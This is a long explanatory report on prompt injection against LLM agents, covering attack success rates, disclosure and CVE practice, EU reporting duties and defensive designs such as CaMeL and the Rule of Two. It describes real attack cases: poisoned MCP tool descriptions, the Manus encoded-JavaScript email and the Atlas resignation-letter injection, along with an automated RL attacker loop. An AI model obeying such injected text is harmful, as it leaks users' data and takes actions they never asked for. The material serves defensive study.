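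The same card compares models using 1,130 attacks from a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with government institutes and AI developers. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 2.0 per cent chance of success against Opus 5, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test was demanding but static, because the attacks came from a fixed collection.

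Figures from different system cards are hard to compare. Opus 4.6's card, which VentureBeat described in February 2026, reported an attack success rate of 0 per cent over 200 attempts in a coding test. The Opus 5 card reports 7.03 per cent for the newer Opus 4.8 in coding. Opus 4.8 may be weaker, or the later test may have been harder. When Opus 4.6 worked through a computer's screen, attackers breached it in 78.6 per cent of cases by the 200th attempt without safeguards, and in 57.1 per cent with them.

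According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services. Later, in *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the usual robustness tests had become too easy for its latest models, and described an automated attacker it had trained to find new weaknesses.

Gray Swan now publishes its own comparison of models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives success rates within 15 attacks, from 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan says it funds these public tests independently, although it also supplied the attack tool for two of the Opus 5 tests. A buyer can use these figures to avoid the weakest models, but they don't measure how the buyer's own application would fare with its particular tools and instructions.

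### When a candidate defence becomes an established control

A low attack success rate justifies confidence in a defence only if the test could have exposed a weakness. The same attackers, with the same budget, should be able to break the system when the defence is off. Nasr and colleagues met this condition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, since their search succeeded every time when the model had no added defence. If the search had then failed against one of the filters, that would have been evidence that the filter worked.

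Even if a defence stops every attack in a test, the number of attempts limits how low a success rate the test can establish. If an attacker fails in all of n independent attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For the 15,000 attacks on the output check, that is 0.02 per cent. In the browser test, attempts within a scenario are probably related, so it is safer to count the 129 scenarios instead, which gives 2.3 per cent. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test, and a new attack method could succeed more often.

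A defence should therefore also work for a reason that does not depend on recognising every attack. Parameterised queries do, and so does randomised smoothing for small changes. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out how to test defences that check an agent's actions from outside the model. In these tests, the attacker knows the rules and tries to forge the labels that show where data came from and to trick people into approving harmful actions. If strong attacks of this kind almost never succeeded, that would be evidence that these defences are better than the earlier ones, but in June 2026 the researchers considered the question open.

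Before calling a candidate defence an established control, a company should want that explanation, and evidence that several independent teams attacked the defence and failed, even though they knew how it worked and had a realistic budget. The defence must also leave the system useful enough for others to adopt it. The company should state which attacks and setting its claim covers, and someone should repeat the test when the model changes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* found that a single update made a model more robust in some respects and less robust in others.

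The rule that the mail assistant may write only to addresses in the customer database could meet this standard, if the claim covers only who receives the mail. The injection filter could not meet it yet, even if it stopped all 1,000 adaptive attacks in a test, because nobody can explain why an attack with new wording should fail. The filter would stay in the threat table as a candidate defence, with the test result in the evidence column.

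## How gaps are found and reported in systems already in use

Testing before release covers only the attacks that the testers thought of and had time to try. Once the mail assistant is running, strangers will send it emails that no tester wrote, the supplier will update the model, and the company's developers may connect new tools. Some control gaps are therefore found only when the system is in use. Outside researchers, the company's staff or the supplier may find them.

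### Where the reports come from

PromptArmor, which publishes research on attacks against AI products, found a gap in the mail assistant Superhuman AI. When a user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail, a prompt injection in one untrusted email made it submit the contents of dozens of other emails, some containing financial, legal or medical information, to the attacker's online form. PromptArmor says Superhuman fixed the problem promptly.

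Some developers pay for such reports through bug bounties. Meta runs one for Muse, its agent for tasks such as shopping and email. According to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*, more than 630 submissions led to 64 valid findings and about $1.2 million in rewards. Roughly one submission in ten was valid, so a company that opens a bounty also needs staff to separate the valid reports from the rest.

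Logs can reveal an attack that nobody reported. A reviewer at the mail assistant's company might notice that the assistant tried to open payroll files just after it read a message from a stranger. Suppliers can look for such patterns across all their customers. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the research group Unit 42 that documents 22 indirect injection techniques in use outside the laboratory. But a reviewer has to know roughly what to look for in the logs, and an email that makes the assistant send an ordinary-looking reply may leave nothing odd there.

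An incident investigation starts from a known attack and works back to the weaknesses that allowed it. MITRE has begun to do this quickly for attacks on AI agents and to put the results into ATLAS. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts on a user's own computer without continuous supervision. It covers four cases, all of them the work of security researchers:

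- **25 January:** a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, and could read the passwords and keys stored behind them.
- **26 January:** researchers published a "skill", an add-on for the agent, with a malicious prompt hidden inside. By exploiting weaknesses in the skill registry, they took it past 4,000 downloads within an hour, which made it look trustworthy.
- **1 February:** a researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's machine.
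- **3 February:** the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could inject instructions which then persisted in the agent's later system prompts, so that an attacker could keep sending it commands.

MITRE's report came out six days after the last case. It added seven techniques to ATLAS and matched mitigations to most of the techniques it found. Cunningham and Dotter describe a first "Rapid Response Report", probably this one, as a model for faster investigations.

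The mitigation column reads "Still Under Investigation" for three techniques: getting a user to open a malicious link, changing an agent's configuration, and escaping from the container (the closed environment meant to confine the agent) to the host computer. The one-click attack combined all three. Defences may still exist for techniques marked this way. ATT&CK, for example, also includes Escape to Host and lists several mitigations for it. A team that finds the phrase beside a technique in its own threat table should check other sources for mitigations before it records a control gap.

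### OpenAI's search for attacks on Atlas

A developer can also attack its own product continuously. OpenAI does this for ChatGPT Atlas, a browser whose agent can view pages, click and type on the user's behalf. Soon after Atlas launched in October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that several people had shared successful prompt injections on social media. In one, a web page's buttons hid an action that changed the contents of the user's clipboard.

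OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the automated attacker that the company built to find such attacks first. It is an LLM trained by reinforcement learning, and it works in a loop:

1. The attacker drafts an injection meant to achieve a harmful goal, such as making the agent send an email or a bank payment.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across that injection.
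3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats the simulation several times before it settles on a final version.

Training then rewards the attacker for attacks that work. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because a harmful task may take many steps, and success or failure becomes clear only at the end. The record in the third step gives the attacker much more information than a pass or fail result would. Outsiders cannot get this record because OpenAI does not disclose the agent's reasoning traces. OpenAI hopes that its access to the record, its computing power and its knowledge of its own defences will keep it ahead of outside attackers.

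The attacker found injections that steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. Some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the attacker planted a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply.

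OpenAI responded by training a new version of the agent's model against the attacks that had succeeded and releasing it to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model. OpenAI can use the records of successful attacks to find where monitoring or the system's instructions need to change. When it sees outsiders using a new technique, it can imitate that technique in the same loop.

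OpenAI expects to work on prompt injection for years and does not claim in the post to have closed the gap. It compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people, which nobody expects to eliminate, and says the nature of the attack makes deterministic guarantees difficult. Its stated aim is to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Brave, which makes a competing browser, had also warned that all AI browsers are open to indirect injection.

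OpenAI gives no attack success rates from before and after the update, so its post does not show how much safer Atlas became. The method also has a known limit, since adaptive tests had already broken several defences that relied on training. The post does show that a search inside the company can find serious attacks that neither its own testers nor the public had reported.

### Manus and the email that ran as code

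Manus is an agent that can read a user's Gmail and run code on a server. Researchers at Salt Labs first sent it an email with a hidden instruction, according to their report, which is quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Manus warned the user that the email was malicious, but on closer reading the researchers concluded that it had started to follow the instruction and had stopped only because a security mechanism flagged the action as dangerous.

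The researchers therefore tried to make the action hard to recognise by encoding the instruction in several ways. The encoding that worked was an obscure style of JavaScript that uses very few different characters. Manus ran the text, apparently to decode it so that it could read it. The researchers' code was harmless and ran on Manus's server. Manus warned the user only afterwards.

Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says it is no longer exploitable. Neither Salt Labs nor TechRadar describes the repair, so it is unclear whether it would stop the same attack in a different encoding. A repair that only recognises that style of JavaScript would leave attackers free to look for another encoding, while one that prevents the server from running anything that came from an email would work regardless of the encoding.

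Even the stronger repair would leave other routes from an injected instruction to a harmful action. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* demonstrates one, in which injected text made Manus use one of its own tools to open its internal code editor to the internet and then send the attacker the address and password. The tool required no human approval. Blocking code in emails would not have prevented this, because the agent only used a tool it was allowed to use.

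TechRadar suggests that other attacks on Manus would probably still work. That inference is reasonable because the repair addressed one route and the model still reads text written by strangers, but nobody appears to have published a test of variations of the attack on the repaired system.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools, which Anthropic launched in November 2024. A program called an MCP server offers one or more tools and sends a written description of each. The agent's software adds these descriptions to the prompt so that the model can select the right tool at the right time. If the mail assistant's developers connected a courier's parcel-tracking server, the courier's description would enter the model's input alongside the system prompt and the customer's email.

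Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) showed that a dishonest server could steal private data by putting instructions in a tool's description. The company's researchers wrote a tool that supposedly added two numbers, but its description also told the model to read private files and pass their contents along as an extra input. When they connected it to Cursor, a popular coding agent, Cursor read the user's secret login keys and sent them to the server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call first, but the approval window didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the keys.

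In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to two servers, a legitimate one for sending email and a malicious one for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained a false rule about how to send email. Cursor then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The user never had to use the malicious tool, because connecting its server was enough to put the description in the prompt.

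The table shows this finding alongside the other events. The dates come from a timeline by Zhang and colleagues, and the last column is an assessment of what each event did about poisoned descriptions.

| Date | Event | Effect on poisoned descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | MCP launches without authentication | Agents read descriptions from any server they connect to |
| March 2025 | The protocol adds authentication | None |
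| April 2025 | Invariant Labs publishes the attack | Users learn of the risk, and the first candidate defences appear |
| August 2025 | A benchmark called MCPTox measures the attack | It succeeds 72.8 per cent of the time against one model, o1-mini |
| January 2026 | Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, publishes a governance framework for agents | Organisations get guidance, but the protocol does not change |

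MCP added authentication a month before Invariant Labs published its finding, so it cannot have been a response to that finding. Authentication also solves a different problem, which is how to keep strangers from using a server that holds private data. Under OAuth 2.1, the standard MCP adopted, the user logs in and the agent's software receives a token, which the server checks before it hands over any data. An addition called PKCE ties the login to the program that started it, so that someone who intercepts the login code can't use it.

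A poisoned description comes from the server at the other end of that connection. The user chose the server, the login succeeded, and the token is valid. Authentication may confirm which company sent the description, but it does not check whether the description is deceptive. The model has no reliable way to keep the text from influencing its use of other tools. Willison calls this another case of the confused deputy.

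Invariant Labs recommends three measures. Software could show users the full tool descriptions, which helps only if people read them and can spot what is wrong. It could also pin each tool, which means storing a hash of the approved description and refusing the tool if the description changes. This established way to detect changes stops what the company calls a "rug pull", where a server provides a harmless description until the user approves it and then replaces it. But a hash can't show that the first description was harmless. The third measure is to enforce boundaries between servers, so that data from one cannot reach another. That would limit some thefts whatever the description contained, but it would also prevent some useful combinations of tools.

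Ten days after the notification, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner that looks for poisoned descriptions and for changes to approved ones. The company sells security products for agents, so it had a commercial interest in the problem it reported, but its experiments were specific enough for others to repeat. Such a scanner can detect changes exactly, but its method for recognising malicious wording is a candidate defence, like the mail assistant's injection filter.

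Zhang and colleagues stress that the first government framework for agents came 14 months after the launch of MCP. They compare this with the six years between the first description of SQL injection and OWASP's first list of the top ten web risks, though they acknowledge that the two intervals end in different kinds of event. The 14 months also do not measure how long users waited for protection, because a governance framework can direct organisations to check their tools without giving them a reliable way to do so.

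### Whether a variation still works

When a supplier announces a repair, it may have blocked one attack or every attack that works in the same way. To find out which, a tester repeats the attack with the same goal but changes the wording, then the language or encoding, then where the text sits (in an attachment instead of the message, for example), and finally the tool that the agent misuses. If any variation works, the supplier has patched only an instance of the attack. If all of them fail, and someone can explain why any other variation would fail too, the supplier has closed the whole class of attacks.

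Two of the Muse findings that eWEEK describes show the difference. The $300,000 reward was for a flaw in authentication. A proxy, a program that passes on requests, labeled each request, and the system trusted any request with that label. After Meta moved the system, a second proxy caused outside requests to carry the label too, so a researcher could read conversations and access tokens on test machines. Meta shut the service down and stopped trusting local requests. Rewording a request cannot defeat this change, because the system no longer relies on the label.

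The other finding, which earned $90,000, was that a malicious web page could imitate the messages of Muse's browsing tool and get the agent to take actions that its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says that its classifiers now detect the original attack and 100 variations of it. Testing variations is better than testing the original alone, but nobody outside Meta has validated the result, and Meta has not published how often the classifiers block harmless pages. Even if the 100 variations were a random sample of all possible ones, up to about 3 per cent of all variations could still get through, and an attacker would not choose among them at random.

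News reports sometimes group attacks that have an established control with attacks that have none. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) describes four attacks on agents that researchers published within about ten days in July 2026, and argues that they share a single flaw. In one of them, Manifold Security found that any browser extension could fake a click to trigger built-in tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, and so make it read the user's email, because the software never checked whether the click was genuine. Ordinary software can make that check, since browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script. The attack resembles prompt injection in its effect, because an outsider uses the agent's access, but nobody has a comparable check for whether an agent should obey a sentence in an email.

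Anyone who claims to have closed a class of harm also has to say what that class contains. The rule that the mail assistant may write only to addresses in the customer database prevents one class of harm, mail to unknown addresses, so the company should not record it as a defence against prompt injection in general.

### Reporting a flaw that has no fix

Security researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the supplier privately, give it time to write a patch, and then publish. The US-based CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports that affect several suppliers, normally publishes 45 days after it first contacts them, whether or not a patch exists. The deadline puts pressure on a supplier that could fix a flaw but has not done so. Pressure will not produce a patch for prompt injection as a whole, but a deadline still gives the supplier time to close the reported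 route of attack, limit what the agent can do, and warn its customers.

A researcher who finds a gap often doesn't know whom to tell. If a hidden sentence makes the mail assistant leak files, the company can restrict the assistant's access, and the model's supplier can train the model to resist such sentences. If the sentence arrived in a tool description, the tool's maker can remove it. The same sentence may also work on competing products that the researcher hasn't tested. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports a case from the 2026 Black Hat security conference in which one malicious report on the code-sharing site GitHub could lead to an attack on three suppliers' coding agents. All three suppliers released mitigations, but organisations that had set up similar automation themselves could remain exposed, and the researchers had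 no list of those organisations.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI lags far behind that for software security, and makes three proposals. Researchers should report flaws on a standard form, so that suppliers can reproduce the flaws and sort the reports more easily. Suppliers should accept reports on a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. The field should also set up a way to send each report to everyone the flaw may affect, because many jailbreaks and other flaws transfer from one supplier's model to another's. This third proposal matters most where no established control exists, since one supplier's repair then protects only its own users.

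A report on an LLM also has to say how often the attack works, which reports on ordinary software can usually leave out. The same input may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so "It worked in 7 of 20 attempts on 3 October, with file search switched on" is much more useful to the supplier than a screenshot of one success. The report should give the model's version, the tools and permissions involved, and whose data the attacker could reach. If the researcher has tried variations, the report should list which of them worked, so that the supplier can judge how narrow a repair would be.

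Researchers disagree about how much to publish. Invariant Labs printed its malicious tool descriptions in full, which let others confirm the finding but also gave attackers a template. Where no general fix exists, there is a strong case for publishing the mechanism, because operators need to know about it to restrict their own systems, and waiting for a complete fix could mean waiting indefinitely. The exact text adds little for that purpose. A sensible compromise is to publish the mechanism, the affected products and the available restrictions, and to give the working text only to suppliers and people who need it for testing.

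Suppliers face a similar decision. In September 2026, Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* described a flaw that could have let an attacker reach a Muse user's emails and files. An outside researcher had reported it through the bounty programme. Meta added a clearer safety warning to Muse, but the public learned of the flaw from an internal incident report that The Information had seen. A warning can help users decide what to connect to an agent, and it would help more if it included the kind of attack that had worked.

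### CVE identifiers, and what counts as a vulnerability

The usual public record of a flaw is an entry in the CVE database, which gives each vulnerability an identifier so that everyone can refer to the same one. Many large suppliers assign these identifiers for their own products. If a supplier refuses to assign one, the researcher can appeal to a higher body in the CVE programme. An entry can also be labelled as disputed.

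Prompt injection attacks can receive a CVE identifier. Zhang and colleagues list EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in which an attacker could get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking on anything. Anthropic assigned CVE-2026-54316 to the flaw in its coding agent that eSecurity Planet describes. Each entry refers to one product, which its supplier could repair.

A general weakness does not fit the CVE format, because it has no single supplier and no version that fixes it. Two widely used MCP programs received identifiers in 2025 for flaws that let an attacker run code: CVE-2025-49596 in MCP Inspector, and CVE-2025-6514 in mcp-remote, which had been downloaded more than 437,000 times. Tool poisoning affects agents from many suppliers, but seems to have no CVE identifier as a weakness of the protocol. MITRE has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, in its separate list of weakness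 types. A company that watches only for new CVE entries will therefore learn about individual repairs but could miss the gap that remains.

Suppliers and researchers also disagree about which injections are vulnerabilities. In January 2026, BleepingComputer reported in *Are Copilot prompt injection flaws vulnerabilities or AI limits?* that Microsoft had turned down four reports from the engineer John Russell, who considered the findings vulnerabilities. One concerned a way to make Copilot reveal its system prompt. Microsoft said a finding does not qualify as a vulnerability if it crosses no security boundary, for instance because it affects only the session of the user who made the request.

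Microsoft's test is reasonable for direct injection. A user who talks a chatbot into revealing its instructions learns something the developer wants kept private, but may not gain access to anyone else's data. The result is different when the text comes from a third party. In EchoLeak, an outsider's text led to the loss of the user's data, so the attack crossed a boundary even though the underlying weakness was well known. The supplier can't remove the cause, because prompt injection follows from how LLMs behave, but the loss of data is still unacceptable, and the supplier could still restrict what the agent does with untrusted text.

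Bounty rules have moved towards this distinction. Google's AI bounty programme, announced in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks and other problems with what a model writes, and directs people to report them inside the product. It pays for attacks in which an attacker's text makes a Google product change a victim's account or leak the victim's data. Meta's payment for the fake tool messages in Muse follows the same logic. A researcher does better to demonstrate the effect on a test account and report that, because a report that only shows the model following the researcher's instruction is easy to dismiss.

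### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union now requires some reports. The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that a manufacturer places on the EU market. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027, but the duty to report started on 11 September 2026 and also applies to products already on sale.

A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that someone is actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. It files the report on a single platform, which passes it to the national computer security team responsible and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The deadlines run as follows:

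| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

The manufacturer must also inform the affected users and, where necessary, tell them how they can reduce the risk.

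These rules are not limited to flaws that have a fix. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and a flaw that lets an injected email make a product leak files seems to meet that definition. The early deadlines start when the manufacturer learns of the exploitation. Only the deadline for the final report on a vulnerability depends on a remedy, and a "mitigating" measure is enough to trigger it. A manufacturer that blocked one form of an injection would probably have to file its final report within 14 days, even though variations might still work. No court seems to have ruled on how the definition applies to prompt injection, so a manufacturer could still argue that the model's behaviour is a known limitation.

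Many control gaps also fall outside the duty because a vulnerability counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. The Salt Labs attack on Manus, Invariant Labs' experiments and anything that OpenAI's automated attacker finds in a simulator would not qualify, because they come from good-faith testing. Manufacturers may report such findings voluntarily.

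Whether the Act applies also depends on the type of product. An AI browser that people install on their computers is a product with digital elements, so the Act covers it, along with any remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the browser needs to work. The Act generally doesn't cover a service that people use only through a website, or the mail assistant, as long as the company built it for its own staff and doesn't sell it. If the company began to sell the assistant as installable software, it would become a manufacturer and would have to send an early warning within 24 hours of having reliable evidence that a criminal had used an injected email to steal a customer's files.

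From December 2027, the Act will also require manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy and, on the basis of a risk assessment, to supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The second requirement will be hard to apply to agents that read text from strangers, because their makers already know that they are open to prompt injection and cannot remove this weakness. How it applies may depend on whether regulators count prompt injection itself as the vulnerability, or only the specific routes by which it causes harm in a product.

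## Limiting what a successful attack can do

A company that cannot stop its model from sometimes following an attacker's instructions can still limit the harm by using ordinary software to restrict what the model can do. To judge how much is at stake, David C suggests assuming that, in the worst case, a prompt injection does as much harm as an attacker with direct access to every tool the model can call. An attacker with the mail assistant's tools could search the employee's files and send mail.

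Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, turn this into a principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents can't meet this requirement, but an agent built for one job can.

### Dropping privileges to those of the author

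The rule that David C passes on from Willison and Bista applies this principle. While a stranger's email is in the prompt, the assistant should have only the stranger's privileges, so the software should refuse to search files or write to staff in the employee's name. If the email comes from the warehouse manager, the assistant can keep whatever privileges the manager has. If the prompt contains both emails, the stranger's privileges apply, because either email could have influenced the output.

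*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* traces this idea to a 1977 model by K. J. Biba, in which a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's trust level and may no longer change anything at a higher level. Software can enforce such a rule without interpreting the text, because it only checks who wrote the text and what that person may do.

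It can be difficult to find out who wrote a piece of text. If a colleague forwards a stranger's email, the software may attribute the stranger's text to the colleague. An employee may also copy a paragraph from a web page into a request, and most systems treat everything in the user's request as trusted. *Adaptive Evaluation* found that every system it surveyed was vague about how to label text as trusted or untrusted. The deployed version of one system, FIDES, treats unlabelled text as trusted by default. It is safer to treat such text as a stranger's.

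The software also has to keep the privileges low for as long as the text can influence the model. An email deleted from the screen can still influence it if the words remain in the prompt. The assistant can get its permissions back in a new session with an empty prompt, but any summary or note it wrote after reading the email should keep the stranger's label.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

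Dropping privileges for every piece of text can make an agent nearly useless, so designers have looked for simpler rules about which combinations of abilities are most dangerous. The lethal trifecta is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which can let an attacker steal the private data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names 17 products or features in which researchers had demonstrated such theft, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out.

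An agent can leak data through routes that are easy to overlook, such as requesting a web page, loading an image or offering the user a link to click. Users can also create the trifecta by combining tools from different makers, and no single maker can prevent that. GitHub's MCP server met all three conditions in one tool, because it could read public reports that anyone could file, open private code, and publish changes that others could see.

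Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a 2019 rule for programmers of the Chromium browser. The Chromium rule, which Willison quotes in *Chromium Docs* (2025), tells them to combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version says that an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Its properties are broader than Willison's conditions:

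| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the attack | The agent sees untrusted content | A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs |
| What the attacker wants | The agent can access private data | B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data |
| How the harm happens | The agent can communicate externally in a way that could steal data | C: the agent can change state or communicate externally |
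| Harm covered | Theft of data | Theft of data and harmful actions |
| If a task needs all three | Avoid the combination | A person, or another reliable check, must supervise the agent |

To "change state" is to alter something outside the conversation, such as by deleting a file or making a payment. Suppose an agent reads outside mail and can delete company records but cannot send anything out. It lacks one condition of the trifecta but has all three of Meta's properties. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the broader rule because his own covers only data theft.

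Meta applies its rule to a hypothetical email agent in three ways. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes property A. It could work without sensitive data, as in a test environment, which removes B. Or it could send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. An agent may also change its configuration during a session. For example, it could search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

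### Attacks that need only two properties

Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, objects that attacks have already worked with only two of the properties present. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), which reports his talk, does not identify the research he was referring to, but such attacks are easy to imagine. An assistant with no access to private data could still obey an injected instruction to send a false invoice from the company's address. An assistant that can read private data but not send anything could give the employee a false summary.

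Willison similarly wrote, in an update to his post, that Meta's diagram was wrong to mark the pair of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as "safe". The remaining pair, private data and the ability to act, depends on keeping attackers' text out entirely. That fails if a trusted sender's account is hijacked or a trusted colleague forwards a malicious email.

Neither rule guarantees safety, however. Meta says that its rule is meant to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and that designs which satisfy it can still fail. Fogel calls both rules helpful for reducing the damage. His objection shows that two properties can still be unsafe, but the rules remain useful because they quickly identify the designs in which an attack could do the most damage. Even that benefit depends on ordinary software blocking the missing property, because an assistant whose system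 prompt tells it never to send mail can still send it.

### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, is meant to keep all three abilities while controlling how data moves between them. It improves on a design in Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which uses two models. A privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns its results as named references. The privileged model can then issue an instruction such as "show summary 1 to the user" without reading the summary.

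The CaMeL paper identifies a weakness in this arrangement. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, so an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker while following its original plan exactly.

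CaMeL deals with this by tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it works:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request, and writes a program for the task in a restricted form of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time and calls the tools it names.
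3. When a step involves reading untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value of a specified type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. They record where the value came from and who may read it, and any value computed from it inherits that history.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. It then allows the call, blocks it, or asks the user.

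Suppose an employee asks the mail assistant to send the delivery schedule to a new buyer whose address is in this morning's email. The program has four steps: get the email, extract the address, find the schedule and send it. If the email also contains an instruction to attach the price list, the price list isn't attached, because no step in the program does that. If text in the email causes the quarantined model to return a different address, that address is still tagged as coming from outside mail. Under a policy that allows files to be sent only to known addresses, the software stops and asks the employee.

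The protection comes from the interpreter and the policy, so it doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack. But the policy has to be right. If the company's policy let any address receive any file, the schedule would still go to the attacker even though the tags were accurate.

### What CaMeL costs and leaves open

AgentDojo, which Nasr and colleagues also used, is a set of 97 simulated office tasks and 629 security cases. *Adaptive Evaluation* reports that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and that no injection succeeded within the threat model CaMeL's designers had set. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so each request costs more.

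These results come from a fixed set of attacks, so the argument for CaMeL depends more on its mechanism. An attacker would have to look for one of the several things the mechanism doesn't cover.

CaMeL is explicitly not designed to stop attacks whose only result is misleading text. If an employee asks for a summary of an email, the program correctly fetches the email, summarises it and shows the result, even if an injection has made the summary false.

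They also demonstrated two side channels, which are indirect ways for information to escape. If a program does something visible only when a private value meets some condition, an outsider who sees whether it happened learns something about the value, even though the program never sent it. One of the two leaks used errors that the attacker could trigger. A system that only tracks copies of data misses side-channel leaks.

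Some tasks also conflict with the design because they make an action depend on untrusted text, such as "Read this email and, if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar." CaMeL handles these tasks by asking the user, but an attacker can then try to deceive the user instead of the model. *Adaptive Evaluation* describes this as the deepest open problem for such designs, because nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks can be made secure.

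Finally, someone has to write the security policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through himself. He still calls CaMeL the first credible mitigation he has seen that doesn't rely on adding more AI.

### Six design patterns

Many applications need less than CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, each of which gives up some flexibility to limit what untrusted text can do:

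| Pattern | What it forbids | What it costs | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Developers must foresee every useful action | Get the model to pick the wrong permitted action |
| Plan, then execute | Outside text cannot add or change the planned tool calls | The agent cannot choose its next action from what it finds | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
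| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The task must split into independent pieces | Get a false answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools never reads outside text | The planner must work with data it cannot see | Tamper with the text that the quarantined model produces |
| Code, then execute | Outside text cannot change the program | The model must write a complete program in advance | Change the data that passes through the program |
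| Context minimisation | The user's words leave the prompt before the model writes its answer | The answer cannot use details that the software removed | Influence the step that happened before the removal |

Plan-then-execute and code-then-execute are closely related, and CaMeL adds tags and policies to code-then-execute. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes plan-then-execute more formally, with a monitor that allows only the planned tool calls. The design can also include a "sanitiser" that rewrites untrusted text before the model reads it.

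Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, because no single pattern is likely to be enough for every use. They apply the patterns to ten applications, including an email and calendar assistant much like the one at the invented company. They argue that untrusted text should very rarely determine which actions that assistant takes or in what order, so planning the actions in advance would make it only slightly less useful.

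This holds for a request like "send today's schedule to my boss". It is harder to accept for another of their examples, in which the user tells the assistant to reply with whatever information the sender wants. The steps are predictable (read the email, search, reply), but the sender's words determine what the assistant searches for. The researchers acknowledge that a hidden instruction could make it search for additional secrets and encode them in the reply. The mail assistant routinely does this kind of work, so a fixed plan alone would not protect it.

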